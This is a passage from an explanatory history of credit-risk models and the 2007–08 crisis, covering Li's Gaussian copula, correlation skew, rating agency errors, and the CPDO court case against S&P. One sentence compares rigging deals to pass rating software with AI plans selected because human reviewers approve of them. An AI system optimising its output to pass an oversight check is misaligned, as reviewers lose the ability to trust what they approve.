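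The standard version of the model makes no allowance for such errors, since it treats the default probability as "fixed and known", in the words of *A Generalized Single Factor Model of Portfolio Credit Risk*. Experience does not reliably correct them either. When ρ rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the median loss falls from 4.1 percent of the pool to 2.5 percent, because higher correlation makes both low losses and disastrous ones more likely. An investor who judged correlated pools by their results in ordinary times would therefore tend to think them safer than uncorrelated ones.

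Even so, anyone with the formula and a spreadsheet could have varied ρ and seen that the answer depended heavily on it, though nobody could be sure of the correct value.

### What Li added

In 1997 the bank J.P. Morgan released CreditMetrics, software for measuring the risk of a portfolio of loans. It used Vasicek's approach but allowed borrowers to differ. It had no simple formula, so a computer drew correlated random numbers, counted the defaults and repeated the process up to hundreds of thousands of times. Like Vasicek's model, it covered a single period, such as a year, so it could estimate whether companies would default during that period but not when.

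David X. Li, who had trained in Canada as an actuary and statistician, removed that restriction. Insurers pricing annuities for married couples had usually assumed that the spouses' deaths were independent, although the death of one spouse raises the other's risk, an effect known as broken-heart syndrome. Li knew that a former colleague and two other researchers had modeled this effect with a *copula*, a function that combines two separate probability distributions into a joint one. They had found that the effect reduced the value of such an annuity by about 5 percent.

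Li (2000), in *On Default Correlation*, treats a company's default like a person's death. Each company has a distribution of survival times, F(t), which gives the probability that it will have defaulted by time t. The Gaussian copula joins two companies' distributions like this:

P(A defaults by time s and B by time t) = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(F_A(s)), Φ⁻¹(F_B(t)); ρ)

Φ₂ is the two-variable version of Φ, with correlation ρ. If s and t are both one year, this is exactly the CreditMetrics calculation, and Li proves that CreditMetrics had been using a Gaussian copula, though not under that name. His version also works for any other dates, so a bank could use it to value contracts lasting five or ten years.

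Li also recommended taking each company's default probabilities from the current market prices of its debt instead of from historical records. He argued that rating agencies reacted more slowly than markets, and that a trading desk has to calculate its profits from current prices. To show how strongly correlation could affect value, he priced a contract that pays $1 if any of five risky companies defaults within two years. It is worth 58 cents if the companies are independent and 16 cents if they are perfectly correlated.

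Many joint distributions fit the same set of individual default probabilities, and Li says twice in his paper that the problem "has no unique solution." He describes several other copulas and does not claim that the Gaussian one is right. The Gaussian copula spread partly because it was familiar, easy to program and already used in CreditMetrics.

Banks simplified the model further because their computing capacity was limited. A rating agency might analyze a CDO only once, and a simulation of 100,000 scenarios took about two and a half minutes on a personal computer. But an investment bank had to recalculate its position in thousands of tranches every night. At one bank a set of simulations took more than forty hours, and some banks lacked the air conditioning or electricity supply to add computers. The simplified versions used a single factor, "the state of the economy", to account for all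 the correlation, as in Vasicek's original model.

### Joint extremes and the correlation skew

One weakness of the Gaussian copula is how it treats extreme events. Suppose ρ is 0.3 and two borrowers each have a 5 percent chance of default. If the first defaults, the chance that the second does too is about 14 percent. If each has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of default, that chance is about 1.5 percent. As the events become rarer, it falls toward zero, unless ρ is exactly 1. Statisticians call this a lack of *tail dependence*. Other copulas have tail dependence, including one based on the t distribution, which resembles the bell curve but has fatter tails. With those, the chance levels off above zero as the events become rarer.

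The lack of tail dependence makes mass default look almost impossible. With p = 5 percent and ρ = 0.1, the formula gives a chance of about one in ten million that half the pool defaults. If borrowers' fortunes are more closely linked in rare shocks than in ordinary ups and downs, a correlation that describes normal times will greatly understate the risk of mass default. Researchers knew about the issue. In *Correlated Default Processes*, for example, Das and Geng made tail dependence one of their criteria for choosing among copulas for default data from 1987 to 2000.

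The standard version soon proved a poor fit for market prices. In 2003 and 2004 the investment banks created standardized tranches on lists of companies, such as 125 North American firms with sound credit ratings. Dealers could then run the model backwards to find the correlation implied by a tranche's market price. Since correlation is a property of the companies in the pool, every tranche of the same pool should have given the same number. But the most senior tranche always required a higher correlation than the mezzanine tranches, a pattern traders called the *correlation skew*.

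The skew showed that a single correlation could not describe the market, but it did not prove that investors had a better estimate of the risk of catastrophe. One modeler explained that if the formula put the fair payment for insuring the safest tranche at 0.03 percent a year, nobody would bother to read the documents and hire a lawyer for so little, so the market price was higher.

J.P. Morgan's modelers found a way around this. A tranche that covers losses between 3 and 6 percent equals one covering 0 to 6 percent minus one covering 0 to 3 percent. Their method, called *base correlation*, gives each of those two tranches its own correlation. The model could then reproduce market prices exactly, but only because its users had given up the assumption that a pool has one correlation. A model with a separate adjustable number for each price can fit almost any set of prices, so the fit was poor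 evidence that the model was right.

### Modelers who disliked their model

MacKenzie and Taylor Spears, a colleague at the University of Edinburgh, investigated what people in the business thought of the formula. They drew on 114 interviews with traders, modelers, brokers, regulators, rating agency staff and others. Twenty-nine of the interviews took place before the crisis began in the summer of 2007, so hindsight about it did not affect them. The sample included 29 modelers, eight of whom gave interviews before the crisis.

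*A device for being able to book P&L* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014) uses the term "model dopes" for people who accept a model's output without thinking. The interviews did not support the press's frequent description of bankers in this way. Five of the eight modelers interviewed before the crisis gave an opinion of the Gaussian copula, and four were critical, including three who had helped develop it. The most junior of the five came closest to defending it. He praised its speed and convenience but admitted that it underestimated extreme events and did not fit market prices well, and he was experimenting with the t distribution.

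Five people are a small sample, and the interviewers had not set out to ask whether the formula was valid. A market upset in 2005 may also have influenced some of the five. But specialist magazines were printing one of their two main complaints at the time, and later interviewees repeated both.

Everyone complained about the correlation skew, but several modelers also objected that the Gaussian copula lacked the foundation of the options theory that had made Scholes and Merton famous. In that theory, a bank can offset the risk of an option by continually trading the underlying shares, and the cost of doing so determines the option's price. If the market price differs, a trader can make a nearly riskless profit, which pushes the price back. One modeler said before the crisis that the Gaussian copula was not really a model but "an elaborate interpolation", a way of filling in prices between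 the ones already known. MacKenzie's certainty trough would lead one to expect this unease among a model's producers.

Li's presentations show a change of tone. *The Valuation of Basket Credit Derivatives* (Li, December 2000) includes the heading "The Joy of Copula Functions". *Theoretical Problems in Credit Portfolio Modeling* (Li, 2017) lists the Gaussian version's faults: its theoretical justification is incomplete, it sometimes fails to match market prices, and hedges based on it perform poorly for some tranches. Li also thinks it makes correlation too strong in one respect, so its critics disagreed about the direction of its errors.

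### Ten years' profit on the first day

Until about 2005, the modelers had no good alternative to the Gaussian copula for CDOs. When better-founded models appeared, MacKenzie and Spears found only one bank that adopted one, and it was a small participant in the market. They attribute the low uptake mainly to how banks recorded profits and controlled risk.

Suppose a trader sells a ten-year contract for $100 million and the bank's model values it at $95 million. The bank could record the $5 million difference as it comes in, at $500,000 a year, or all at once. Traders strongly preferred the second method, known as *day-one profit*, because their annual bonuses depended on recorded profits and almost all expected to leave before the ten years were up. One interviewee recalled that in the market's early years traders had sold contracts for 100 cents on the dollar when their own bank's system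 valued them at about 70. One such trade could produce $20 million of profit on paper.

The energy company Enron had also recorded profits from its contracts before earning them. After it went bankrupt in 2001 and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed the following year, regulators and the remaining audit firms became much stricter. A bank that wanted to record day-one profit now had to show that the inputs to its valuation were observable and that the future income was reasonably certain.

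The first requirement was hard to meet because nobody can observe correlation directly. Banks had been using the correlation between companies' share prices instead, which one textbook said had no theoretical justification. With the standardized tranches, a bank could take their market prices, run the Gaussian copula backwards and obtain a correlation that auditors would accept as "observed". The reasoning was circular, since the number existed only if one assumed the model. Auditors accepted it partly because everyone else used the same model.

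To show that the income from a trade was reasonably certain, a bank had to persuade its accountants that it had hedged the trade by taking other positions to offset its risks. Traders need a model to work out the right hedge, and the risk controllers almost always used the Gaussian copula. A trader who used a different model would hold different hedges, which would look like mistakes to the controllers, and they might then refuse to allow the trade.

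A monthly survey called Totem added to the pressure. It asked banks to price a set of imaginary CDOs, then sent each bank the others' anonymous prices. A bank whose prices were too far from the average received nothing back. Accountants and risk controllers used the results to check their own traders. This showed them whether their bank agreed with its competitors, but not whether the competitors were right, since most banks used the same model with similar inputs.

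In 2007, one modeler said that if he invented a much better model, hedges based on it could lose money for years because the market would still be setting prices with the Gaussian copula. He might eventually be proved right, long after he had left the bank. He thought a model's most important role in investment banking was as "a device for being able to book P&L" (profit and loss).

J.P. Morgan's modelers devised base correlation and promoted it to the rest of the market, but the bank did not at first use the method for its own valuations. It switched about a year later because everyone else had. A modeler there explained that a trader has to know where the price will be tomorrow, and the best way to predict a price is to use the model that other people are using to set it.

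This makes the modelers' behavior easier to understand, but it also means that the banks were largely checking for conformity. The people who signed off on valuations and hedges asked whether a trader had followed the market standard, and nobody's approval depended on whether the standard was any good. Nothing prevented the banks from auditing the formula for its main weaknesses, which competent people had already found.

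### The correlation crisis of May 2005

The formula's users had a warning two years before the credit crisis. It began with demand for mezzanine tranches, which offered good interest and respectable credit ratings. There were too few to go around, so banks created synthetic ones, contracts that imitated a tranche without anybody buying the underlying loans. The client in effect insured the bank against losses on the tranche in return for regular premiums. This left the bank with a lot of insurance it did not want, and it would lose money if the market price of that insurance fell.

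Banks therefore sold similar insurance to hedge funds. The funds paid for it by selling insurance on equity tranches, which brought in more than the mezzanine insurance cost. A fund that chose the right amounts of each could collect a steady income and still be protected against a general change in the companies' creditworthiness. If many companies weakened together, the fund would lose on the equity tranche but gain on the mezzanine. But if only one or two got into trouble, it would lose on the equity tranche and gain almost nothing on the mezzanine. In the model's terms, the funds were betting that correlation would not fall.

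On 5 May 2005, Standard & Poor's cut the ratings of General Motors and Ford to below investment grade. The rest of the economy was doing well, so this was the kind of isolated trouble the funds were exposed to. According to interviewees, one large hedge fund then decided to get out of the trade, though MacKenzie and Spears could not confirm which. To do so, it had to buy back insurance on equity tranches, raising its price, and sell insurance on mezzanine tranches, lowering its price. Other funds with the same positions lost money on both sides and started to get out too, which deepened the losses. Copied trades had caused the same kind of forced selling at LTCM seven years earlier.

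Several hedge funds and some banks lost heavily. The skew became so steep that on some days the standard model failed because no correlation would reproduce the market's prices. This greatly distressed modelers, who could not properly price or hedge anything until the model worked again.

One banker told the *Financial Times* at the time that people had thought the models "almost infallible". A market participant interviewed in January 2007 rejected this, saying that no trader was stupid enough to think such a hedge would work if anything else changed. He was probably right about experienced traders, who made their living from movements in correlation. But like LTCM's partners, they could not see how many others held the same position.

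The crisis soon passed, with no spectacular bankruptcy, and newspapers paid it little attention. The banks went on using the model. In 2007 and 2008 it failed to match market prices far more often, and the banks responded by changing a different assumption. They had assumed that lenders would always recover 40 percent of what a defaulting company owed, and now assumed lower recoveries in bad times. This change made the model work on most days, and it remained the standard.

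### Did one formula cause the crash?

In a February 2009 *Wired* article, *Recipe for Disaster*, Salmon (2009) argued that Li's formula was instrumental in causing the losses that brought down the financial system. In his account, the formula reduced an extremely difficult problem to one simple number, which let banks turn almost any pool of debt into top-rated securities. Banks ignored warnings because they were making so much money. When house prices fell across the United States, defaults that had seemed almost unrelated happened together.

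Salmon reports some of the warnings, and they support the finding that specialists knew about the copula's faults. Paul Wilmott, a consultant and lecturer in quantitative finance, wrote in 1998 that correlations between financial quantities were "notoriously unstable". Investment banks regularly invited Darrell Duffie, a finance professor at Stanford, to explain the copula, and each time he told them it was unsuitable for valuation or risk management. Li himself told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2005 that very few people understood the essence of the model.

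Salmon's article is less reliable on what Li did. In Li's paper, market prices supply each company's own chance of default, and the correlation comes from the CreditMetrics estimates for company assets. Salmon says instead that Li worked out correlations from the prices of credit default swaps, which are insurance contracts against a borrower's default, and that the formula therefore reflected only a few years of rising house prices. Li also did not originate the Gaussian approach. By the time of the crisis, the rating agencies had only partly moved from one-period models like CreditMetrics to the kind Li introduced, and MacKenzie and Spears conclude that the change made little difference.

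They also found that the biggest losses came from CDOs built out of mortgage securities, often by departments other than those that used the sophisticated versions. The derivatives departments that did use them, mostly for corporate debt, also lost money in 2007 and 2008, and one interviewee spoke of losses of a billion dollars. Destroying a global bank would take something like $20 billion to $50 billion, and the mortgage CDOs produced losses on that scale. The rating agencies had assessed those CDOs with simpler Gaussian models, using default records from good years and correlations based largely on judgment.

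The formula still contributed to the disaster, because its results for senior tranches depended heavily on the inputs. But the same formula with higher default probabilities and correlations would have shown that many of those tranches were risky. Salmon himself quotes a former rating agency employee who says that Li is not to blame, and that the danger arose because every trader used the model.

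Salmon says the managers who had the authority to stop ignored the warnings because they lacked the mathematics to follow the modelers' arguments. This may be true of many of them, but the interviews suggest that more mathematics would not have been enough. J.P. Morgan's modelers understood base correlation better than anyone, and their bank still adopted it because its competitors had. Some firms in the mortgage business had no view of their own. When MacKenzie asked a senior figure at a company that managed mortgage-based CDOs which correlation model it had used, he got a blank stare; the company had relied on the rating agencies.

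## Ratings that investors and agencies did not check, 2004 to 2014

Many buyers of mortgage CDOs depended on the rating agencies just as that company did. A rating reduces an analysis that might take a specialist weeks to a few letters, which a buyer can compare with the rating of any other bond. S&P and Fitch rate how likely a security is to default, while Moody's rates the expected loss. Before the crisis, buyers often relied on ratings instead of checking the securities themselves, and official rules encouraged this. MacKenzie (2011), in *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge*, cites a survey in which 74 percent of American fund managers had to observe a minimum rating. Banks had to hold only half as much capital for AAA securities as for other investment-grade ones, according to Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*.

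The agencies had earned their reputation by rating companies' bonds, fewer than 1 percent of which were AAA. They gave the same rating to about 60 percent of structured products, the family of securities that includes CDOs. These products were harder to rate. An analyst could rate a company's bond without considering other companies, but to rate a CDO tranche, the analyst had to know how likely borrowers were to default together.

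One investor learned how fragile the ratings were by asking, without using any mathematics. On 22 March 2007 an associate of Robert Rodriguez, who ran the investment firm First Pacific Advisors, joined a call with Fitch and asked what drove its model of subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with poor credit records. Fitch's staff answered openly that the model relied on borrowers' credit scores and on house prices rising by a few percent a year. They said the model would start to break down if prices stayed flat for a long time, and would break down completely if prices fell by 1 or 2 percent a year. In that case, the damage might reach the AA or AAA tranches.

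### Pooling the middle layers again

Most mortgage CDOs came from two rounds of tranching. A bank first pooled thousands of mortgages and sold tranches of the pool, known as mortgage-backed securities. The AAA tranches sold easily, but only specialists wanted the BBB ones, a few layers down. From 1999, banks pooled BBB tranches from many deals and divided the new pool into tranches again, with most of it rated AAA.

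Coval and colleagues show how this works with two bonds that each have a 10 percent chance of default and default independently. The senior tranche loses money only if both bonds default, which has a 1 percent chance. The junior tranche loses money if either does, which has a 19 percent chance. Pooling that junior tranche with an identical one from another pair of bonds creates a new senior tranche that loses money only if both junior tranches do. The chance of that is 3.6 percent (0.19²), about a third of the original bonds' risk. But if the bonds always default together, every tranche has the same 10 percent risk as the bonds.

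Coval and colleagues then simulated something closer to a real deal. They created 40 pools of 100 bonds, in which each bond had a 5 percent chance of defaulting within five years and paid back half its value if it defaulted. The mezzanine tranche of each pool covered losses between 6 and 12 percent, and the senior tranche covered everything above that. They put the 40 mezzanine tranches into a new pool and divided it at the same points. Finally, they changed the bonds' default probability to see how the ratings would change.

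| Tranche | 5% (original estimate) | 7.5% | 10% | 12.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round, mezzanine | BBB | B | CCC | CC |
| First round, senior | AAA | AAA | A | BBB |
| Second round, mezzanine | AAA | BBB | below the scale | below the scale |
| Second round, senior | AAA | AAA | AAA | B |

The table leaves out the plus and minus signs on ratings. If the true default probability is 7.5 percent instead of 5, the bonds stay within the BB range, but the repooled mezzanine tranche falls from AAA to BBB. At 10 percent, it loses half its expected payoff. The senior tranche of the second round stays AAA until the default probability reaches 12.5 percent, when it drops to B.

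Errors grow in this way because the repooled tranches are thin and all start losing money at the same point. If investors recover half of each defaulted bond, a first-round mezzanine tranche loses nothing unless more than 12 of its 100 bonds default. At a default probability of 5 percent, few pools have more than 12 defaults. At 10 percent many do, and the second-round pool then consists largely of failing securities.

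The simulation is an illustration, and two of its assumptions understate the risk. It treats the 40 pools as independent, although a national fall in house prices would hit them all. It also appears to use a low correlation between bonds. The stated correlation is 0.20, but the results fit Vasicek's model only if 0.20 is each bond's weight on the state of the economy, √ρ, which makes ρ just 0.04. If ρ were 0.2, the first-round mezzanine tranche would have about a 9 percent chance of a loss, not the 2 percent in the simulation, and would not have been investment grade to begin with. More realistic assumptions would thus have produced worse ratings, but would not change the finding that a second round of tranching magnifies errors.

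Even an accurate rating would not have shown investors whether a default was likely to come during a downturn. A corporate bond may default at any time because of the company's own mistakes, but a senior CDO tranche defaults almost only in a severe downturn, when its owner's other investments are also doing badly. Coval and colleagues compare the tranche to insurance against economic catastrophe, and argue that buyers should have demanded a much higher return for it than for a corporate bond with the same rating.

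### Two groups of analysts

At all three agencies, one group of analysts rated mortgage-backed securities and another rated CDOs. When CDOs made of mortgage securities appeared, the CDO group took the mortgage group's ratings as inputs and treated each security much like a corporate bond. Drawing on 87 interviews, MacKenzie found that this division of labor caused little argument. CDO analysts already used their colleagues' ratings of corporate bonds in the same way, and reusing the ratings saved a great deal of work.

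The CDO group still had to decide how closely the mortgage securities were correlated. S&P had seen too few of them default to estimate this reliably, so it used 0.3, the figure it already used for companies in the same industry. It had chosen that figure partly to keep new ratings consistent with an older method. Moody's used a similar figure. One of MacKenzie's interviewees said that a figure of 0.5 would have made CDOs built from BBB mortgage securities unprofitable.

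Treating a mortgage security like a corporate bond was a mistake. A company can fail for reasons of its own, and pooling many companies averages out that risk. A mortgage security already contains thousands of loans from different parts of the country, so most of the risk specific to each loan has averaged out before the security enters a CDO. In Vasicek's model, that leaves only M, the state of the economy, and in the extreme case all the BBB securities fail together or not at all. The mortgage group had given credit for diversification when it rated the securities, and the CDO group gave credit for much of the same diversification again.

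In about 2006 some CDO specialists at one of the agencies checked this out of curiosity. They applied Vasicek's formula to the mortgages themselves, recorded how often the BBB securities failed together, and found a correlation of about 0.8. If each security has a 5 percent chance of default, the chance that more than half of a very large pool defaults is 0.13 percent when the correlation is 0.3. When it is 0.8, the chance is 3.3 percent, about 25 times as high. But the specialists were not responsible for rating mortgage CDOs and knew that their method was crude, and they never wrote up the result.

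For a thorough check, the agency would have had to merge the loan records from every deal in a CDO and follow the cash through both rounds of tranches. MacKenzie's interviewees still considered this impractical after the crisis, mainly because of the computing involved. But the agencies could have found the main fault with the rough check, using the oldest and simplest model in the field.

Repooling also drove out some investors who had been checking the mortgage securities themselves. The traditional buyers of BBB tranches used to get about a week to analyze a deal. By 2005 and 2006 CDOs were buying about 90 percent of these tranches, and buyers often had less than a day for analysis. Some CDO managers tried to avoid the worst lenders, but they still had to buy enough securities to fill their CDOs.

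S&P assumed in its model that about 0.5 percent of BBB subprime securities would default within three years. By July 2009, 56 percent of those issued between 2005 and 2007 had defaulted. Congress's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it rated AAA in 2006. However, only about 0.1 percent of the AAA subprime securities issued between 2005 and 2007 had defaulted by July 2009. The AAA tranches of mortgage CDOs did far worse, because they depended on the BBB securities.

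### More AAA than the model allowed

The ratings would have been too high even if the agencies had followed their models. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 CDOs and found that one leading agency had often approved a larger AAA share than the maximum its main model calculated.

In their earlier draft, Griffin and Tang (2009) report that the approved AAA share was higher than the model's in 84 percent of cases, and that on average the agency added 12.1 percent of the CDO's total value to the AAA tranche. The agency added the most to CDOs for which the model allowed the least AAA. In the lowest fifth of deals by this measure, the model allowed 42.6 percent on average and the agency approved 69.4 percent. In the highest fifth, where the model allowed about 85 percent, the agency added essentially nothing.

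The agency also departed from its own definition of AAA. Before April 2007, 91.2 percent of the AAA-rated CDOs met only its default-rate standard for AA, one grade lower. Taking both departures together, Griffin and Tang estimate that the average AAA tranche had enough protection against losses for only a BBB rating.

Rating agencies had many good reasons to override the Gaussian copula model. For example, a manager's long experience or an insurance policy might justify a larger AAA tranche. But Griffin and Tang found that such features did not explain the adjustments, and that CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. If the analysts' judgment had been useful, those CDOs should have held up better than the model predicted.

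### Deals designed to pass

CDO arrangers had free access to the agencies' rating software, as Griffin and Tang describe, and usually knew the likely result before they asked for a rating. If a deal fell short of the ratings they wanted, they could change the size of the tranches or other terms and run the software again. A prospectus often made particular ratings a condition of the sale, so the arranger had to keep adjusting the deal until it got them.

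According to a passage in Marginal Revolution's *How did the credit rating agencies misfire?* (2008), once an agency has fixed its formulas, people in the market can look for assets that score well on them and build a CDO whose tranches sell for more than the assets are worth. The profit may come entirely from errors in the ratings. The passage describes this view as hard to test but persuasive.

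Suppose an arranger has 1,000 possible pools that are all equally risky, and the rating model misjudges each by a random amount that follows a bell curve. Even if the model is right on average, the arranger can submit the pool that scores best, which will typically look safer than it is by more than three standard deviations of the model's errors. If the agency reruns the same model on that pool, it will get the same overly favorable result. A test that is accurate enough for deals chosen at random can therefore be a poor one for deals selected because they pass it. The same problem arises when AI plans are selected because human reviewers approve of them.

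### Bad assets that a buyer cannot find

A seller may also know which assets are bad and place them where they will harm the buyer most. In *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (2010), the computer scientists Sanjeev Arora, Boaz Barak and Rong Ge and the economist Markus Brunnermeier showed that a buyer may be unable to detect such tampering even with a complete list of what is in every security.

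In a hypothetical example, a seller owns 1,000 assets and knows that 100 of them are "lemons", likely to default. The seller creates many derivatives, each based on a different selection of the assets, and a derivative stops paying if too many of its assets default. An honest seller chooses the assets at random, so about a tenth of each selection consists of lemons and the derivatives can absorb the expected losses. A dishonest seller puts enough extra lemons into a small group of derivatives to make them fail, and makes the other selections look random.

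The derivatives and assets can be drawn as a network, with a line from each derivative to every asset it depends on. The tampering leaves a small group of derivatives and a small group of assets with more lines between them than chance would produce. Computer scientists call finding such groups the *densest subgraph problem*. The buyer does not know which assets or derivatives to look at, and there are roughly 10^140 ways to choose 100 assets out of 1,000. Some methods are faster than trying every choice, but none is known to work in a reasonable time on large networks when the groups are small and the extra lines are few enough.

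The result depends on the unproven conjecture that no fast method exists. It also requires a seller who has many assets to choose from, can arrange them freely, and knows things about their quality that the buyer doesn't. A buyer who could recognize a lemon by reading its loan files would not need to find the pattern. A lottery that assigned assets to derivatives would remove the seller's opportunity to tamper.

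In this case, an audit from the available information would be impossible in practice, but most mortgage CDOs had faults that a rough calculation or a few questions would have revealed. Some sellers did let interested parties influence the contents. In April 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission brought a civil fraud case against Goldman Sachs, alleging that the hedge fund manager John Paulson had influenced the choice of assets in a CDO he was betting against. Buyers of that CDO needed to know who had helped choose its assets, and telling them would have required no computation.

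### UBS and AIG

UBS, which had lost heavily on Long-Term Capital Management, wrote off $21.9 billion on mortgage CDOs, according to MacKenzie. In April 2008 it reported to its shareholders on how this had happened. Much of the loss was on *super-senior* tranches, the safest part of the AAA layer, which UBS had kept from its own CDOs or bought from other banks.

UBS's risk controllers used the AAA rating to choose the price history for their value-at-risk model. Prices of AAA securities had barely moved in the previous five years, so the model showed very little risk even on positions that UBS had not insured. On other positions, UBS had bought protection against only the first 2 to 4 percent of losses, because past price movements suggested this would be enough. The controllers did not look through the CDOs to the mortgages underneath, so for these tranches the bank's elaborate risk system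 mostly reproduced the agencies' conclusions.

American International Group (AIG), then the world's largest insurer, made a different mistake when it sold banks insurance on super-senior tranches through credit default swaps. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission describes a model that gave AIG a 99.85 percent chance of never having to pay for a real economic loss on these tranches, even in a recession as bad as any since the Second World War. But the model covered only defaults, and many of the contracts also required AIG to hand over collateral if the market value of a tranche fell or if agencies cut AIG's credit rating.

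Suppose AIG had insured a $1 billion tranche and its market price fell to 80 cents on the dollar. The insured bank could ask for up to about $200 million in collateral, even if every borrower was still paying. AIG might eventually get the money back, but it would have to find the cash immediately. LTCM had faced the same problem when its lenders demanded collateral on trades that were likely to become profitable eventually.

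In June 2007 Merrill Lynch seized $850 million of mortgage CDOs from two failing hedge funds and found it could sell them for only about 20 percent of face value. Goldman Sachs made its first large demand for collateral from AIG the following month. Several of AIG's top executives, including its chief risk officer, told the commission they had not known about the swaps' collateral terms until the demands arrived. On 16 September 2008 the American government lent AIG $85 billion. AIG's write-downs on the swaps came to $33.2 billion, about half its total losses.

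AIG could have found this failure condition by reading its own contracts. Judging whether the default model was sound was a separate, harder task, and even a perfect answer would not have saved the company.

### What the Australian councils bought

The CPDO notes that the thirteen New South Wales councils bought were a leveraged bet on the cost of insuring the debts of large companies in North America and Europe, and contained no mortgages. Jagot's court summary explains how the bet worked.

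For every A$1 million that a council invested, the notes in effect sold insurance on A$15 million of corporate debt. At the start, buyers paid about 0.36 percent a year for this insurance, which would bring in A$54,000, or 5.4 percent of the investment. The contracts ran for five and a quarter years, but the notes replaced them with new ones every six months. If the market price of insurance had risen by then, the notes took a loss on the old contracts. A rise from 0.36 to 1 percent would have cost the council roughly A$430,000. But new contracts at 1 percent would bring in A$150,000 a year, so the notes could recover if the price later fell back. If the notes earned enough, they would stop taking risks and pay investors in full. If their value dropped below 10 percent of the original investment, they would close, and the council would lose almost all of its investment.

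ABN Amro knew roughly how S&P would model the notes. It had hired two former S&P employees, and it knew that the notes would be rated AAA only if they defaulted in fewer than 0.728 percent of the simulated market histories. It ran its own simulations and worked out which inputs would give that result. At least one person at S&P later thought that ABN Amro had effectively "gamed" the model.

The most important inputs were the long-run average price of the insurance and its volatility, which measures how sharply the price moves. S&P first proposed a volatility of 35 percent, which it had used for another product based on the same companies. With ABN Amro's other inputs, this would not have produced a AAA rating. ABN Amro wanted 25 percent, and told S&P in five written messages that the historical average was 15 percent, when it was 28 or 29 percent. Jagot could not establish how ABN Amro had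 arrived at 15.

S&P's staff believed the figure, which did its damage indirectly. ABN Amro also wanted S&P to assume that the price of insurance would average 1 percent in the long run, nearly double its historical average. A higher average would normally be a pessimistic assumption, but in this model it improved the notes' performance, possibly because higher prices brought in more income without increasing the number of simulated defaults. S&P's committee thought 1 percent was too high and decided to test lower prices, which it considered more realistic. In those tests it used the false "actual" volatility of 15 percent.

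S&P assumed an average price of 0.4 percent for the first year and 0.8 percent for the other nine. The notes passed on these assumptions, but failed when the 0.4 percent lasted two years instead of one. Jagot called the choice of one year arbitrary and irrational, because S&P's only reason for it was that it produced a AAA rating. She also found that without the error about volatility, S&P would have had no rational basis for rating the notes AAA.

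The councils' notes were a later version of the product. LGFS had been losing the councils' deposits to firms that sold CDOs, and it asked ABN Amro for a highly rated product to compete with them. By 10 October 2006 S&P had realized that the current price of insurance, about 0.32 percent, was too low for the notes to be AAA. It had also decided to raise the volatility assumption to 25 percent. Either correction alone would have ruled out a AAA rating. Yet on 31 October S&P rated the new version AAA without modeling it, reasoning that it copied an earlier one. A senior analyst who had helped to rate the notes wrote that the ratings "had nothing to do with the model!"

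Moody's, like S&P, misjudged CPDOs. The *Financial Times* found in 2008 that a programming error had affected the agency's ratings of them, so a second rating would not have been a reliable check.

By February 2008 the price of insurance had risen and stayed high, which left the councils' notes worth less than 40 percent of what they had cost, and S&P cut the notes' rating to BBB+, which was still investment grade. LGFS's own rules barred it from holding securities with that rating, so it sold its remaining notes to its parent company at a loss of almost A$16 million. The councils kept theirs until the notes closed in October.

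In November 2012 Jagot held that S&P had misled investors and been negligent. By rating the notes AAA, S&P had claimed to hold a reasonable and carefully formed opinion that they were extremely safe, and it knew that this was untrue. She ordered S&P, ABN Amro and LGFS each to bear a third of the councils' losses. She also found that LGFS had breached its duty of loyalty to the councils by not disclosing its own need to sell. LGFS recovered its loss on the notes it had kept, half from S&P and half from ABN Amro.

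Mondaq's *Full Federal Court upholds landmark judgment* reports that the Full Court dismissed all the appeals on 6 June 2014 but allowed one cross-appeal about how to divide the damages. A note by the Federal Court of Australia describes the case as probably the first in which a court had entered judgment against a rating agency for misleading conduct and negligence. Although S&P had no contract with the councils, it owed them a duty of care because it knew that potential investors would rely on its opinion, according to UNSW's *Liability of Credit Rating Agencies Confirmed by Federal Court on Appeal*.

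### Incentives and ignorance

Arrangers paid the agencies to rate their products. By 2006 Moody's earned 44 percent of its revenue from structured products and 32 percent from corporate bonds. An arranger who disliked an agency's rating could go to a competitor. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* finds that agencies raised their ratings above their models' results when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient. Taken together, these findings, the adjustments that Griffin and Tang measured, and S&P's conduct in October 2006 are hard to explain as honest error.

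Analysts' emails are some of the most quoted evidence, but they are weaker. They show that some analysts had doubts, but not how common those doubts were. In one email an analyst complained that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". Griffin and Tang point out that American regulators had examined more than two million emails and found only a few embarrassing ones.

Ignorance explains other facts better than cynicism does. S&P chose its correlation of 0.3 for mortgage securities in 2001, and that figure looked cautious after a 2004 study found an average of only 0.06 for mortgage losses from 1995 to 2002. MacKenzie reports that over the two years to mid-2007 the agencies reduced the share of a typical subprime deal rated below AAA from about 24 to 19 percent. This loosening of standards was small compared with the error in the default assumptions, which were more than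 300 times too low for some grades. People who were cynical about the ratings would also have kept their own money out of the products. One trading group at Morgan Stanley expected trouble and had bet $2 billion against BBB mortgage securities, yet it took on super-senior risk in mortgage CDOs and lost $9 billion.

A comparison by MacKenzie helps to separate the two explanations. The agencies also rated CDOs made from tranches of corporate CDOs, and arrangers paid for those ratings too. In that market, however, the same group of analysts was responsible for both the original tranches and the CDOs made from them, and it examined the underlying companies. This made the CDOs less profitable to build, and the market for them stayed small. If fees alone had determined how carefully the agencies checked, they should have been equally lax in both markets.

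The division of labor therefore seems to have caused the worst error in mortgage CDOs, and the desire for fees made it unlikely that anyone would correct it. An agency that discovered a correlation of 0.8 would have had to stop rating most of these CDOs AAA while its competitors kept doing so. The CPDO case is clearer. S&P did not know the true volatility when it rated the first notes, but it knew enough to refuse by the time it rated the councils' notes.

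Investors with their own money at stake had a better reason to check the ratings, but not all of them did. In about 2006, Goldman Sachs began to evaluate mortgage CDOs by modeling the underlying loans directly, and its results were significantly more pessimistic than those of the usual two-step method. Late that year it decided to sell or hedge its mortgage positions, though MacKenzie could not establish whether the model had influenced the decision. UBS, which had billions of dollars at risk in the same market, kept using the ratings.

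## Rules for checking bank models, 2011 to 2026

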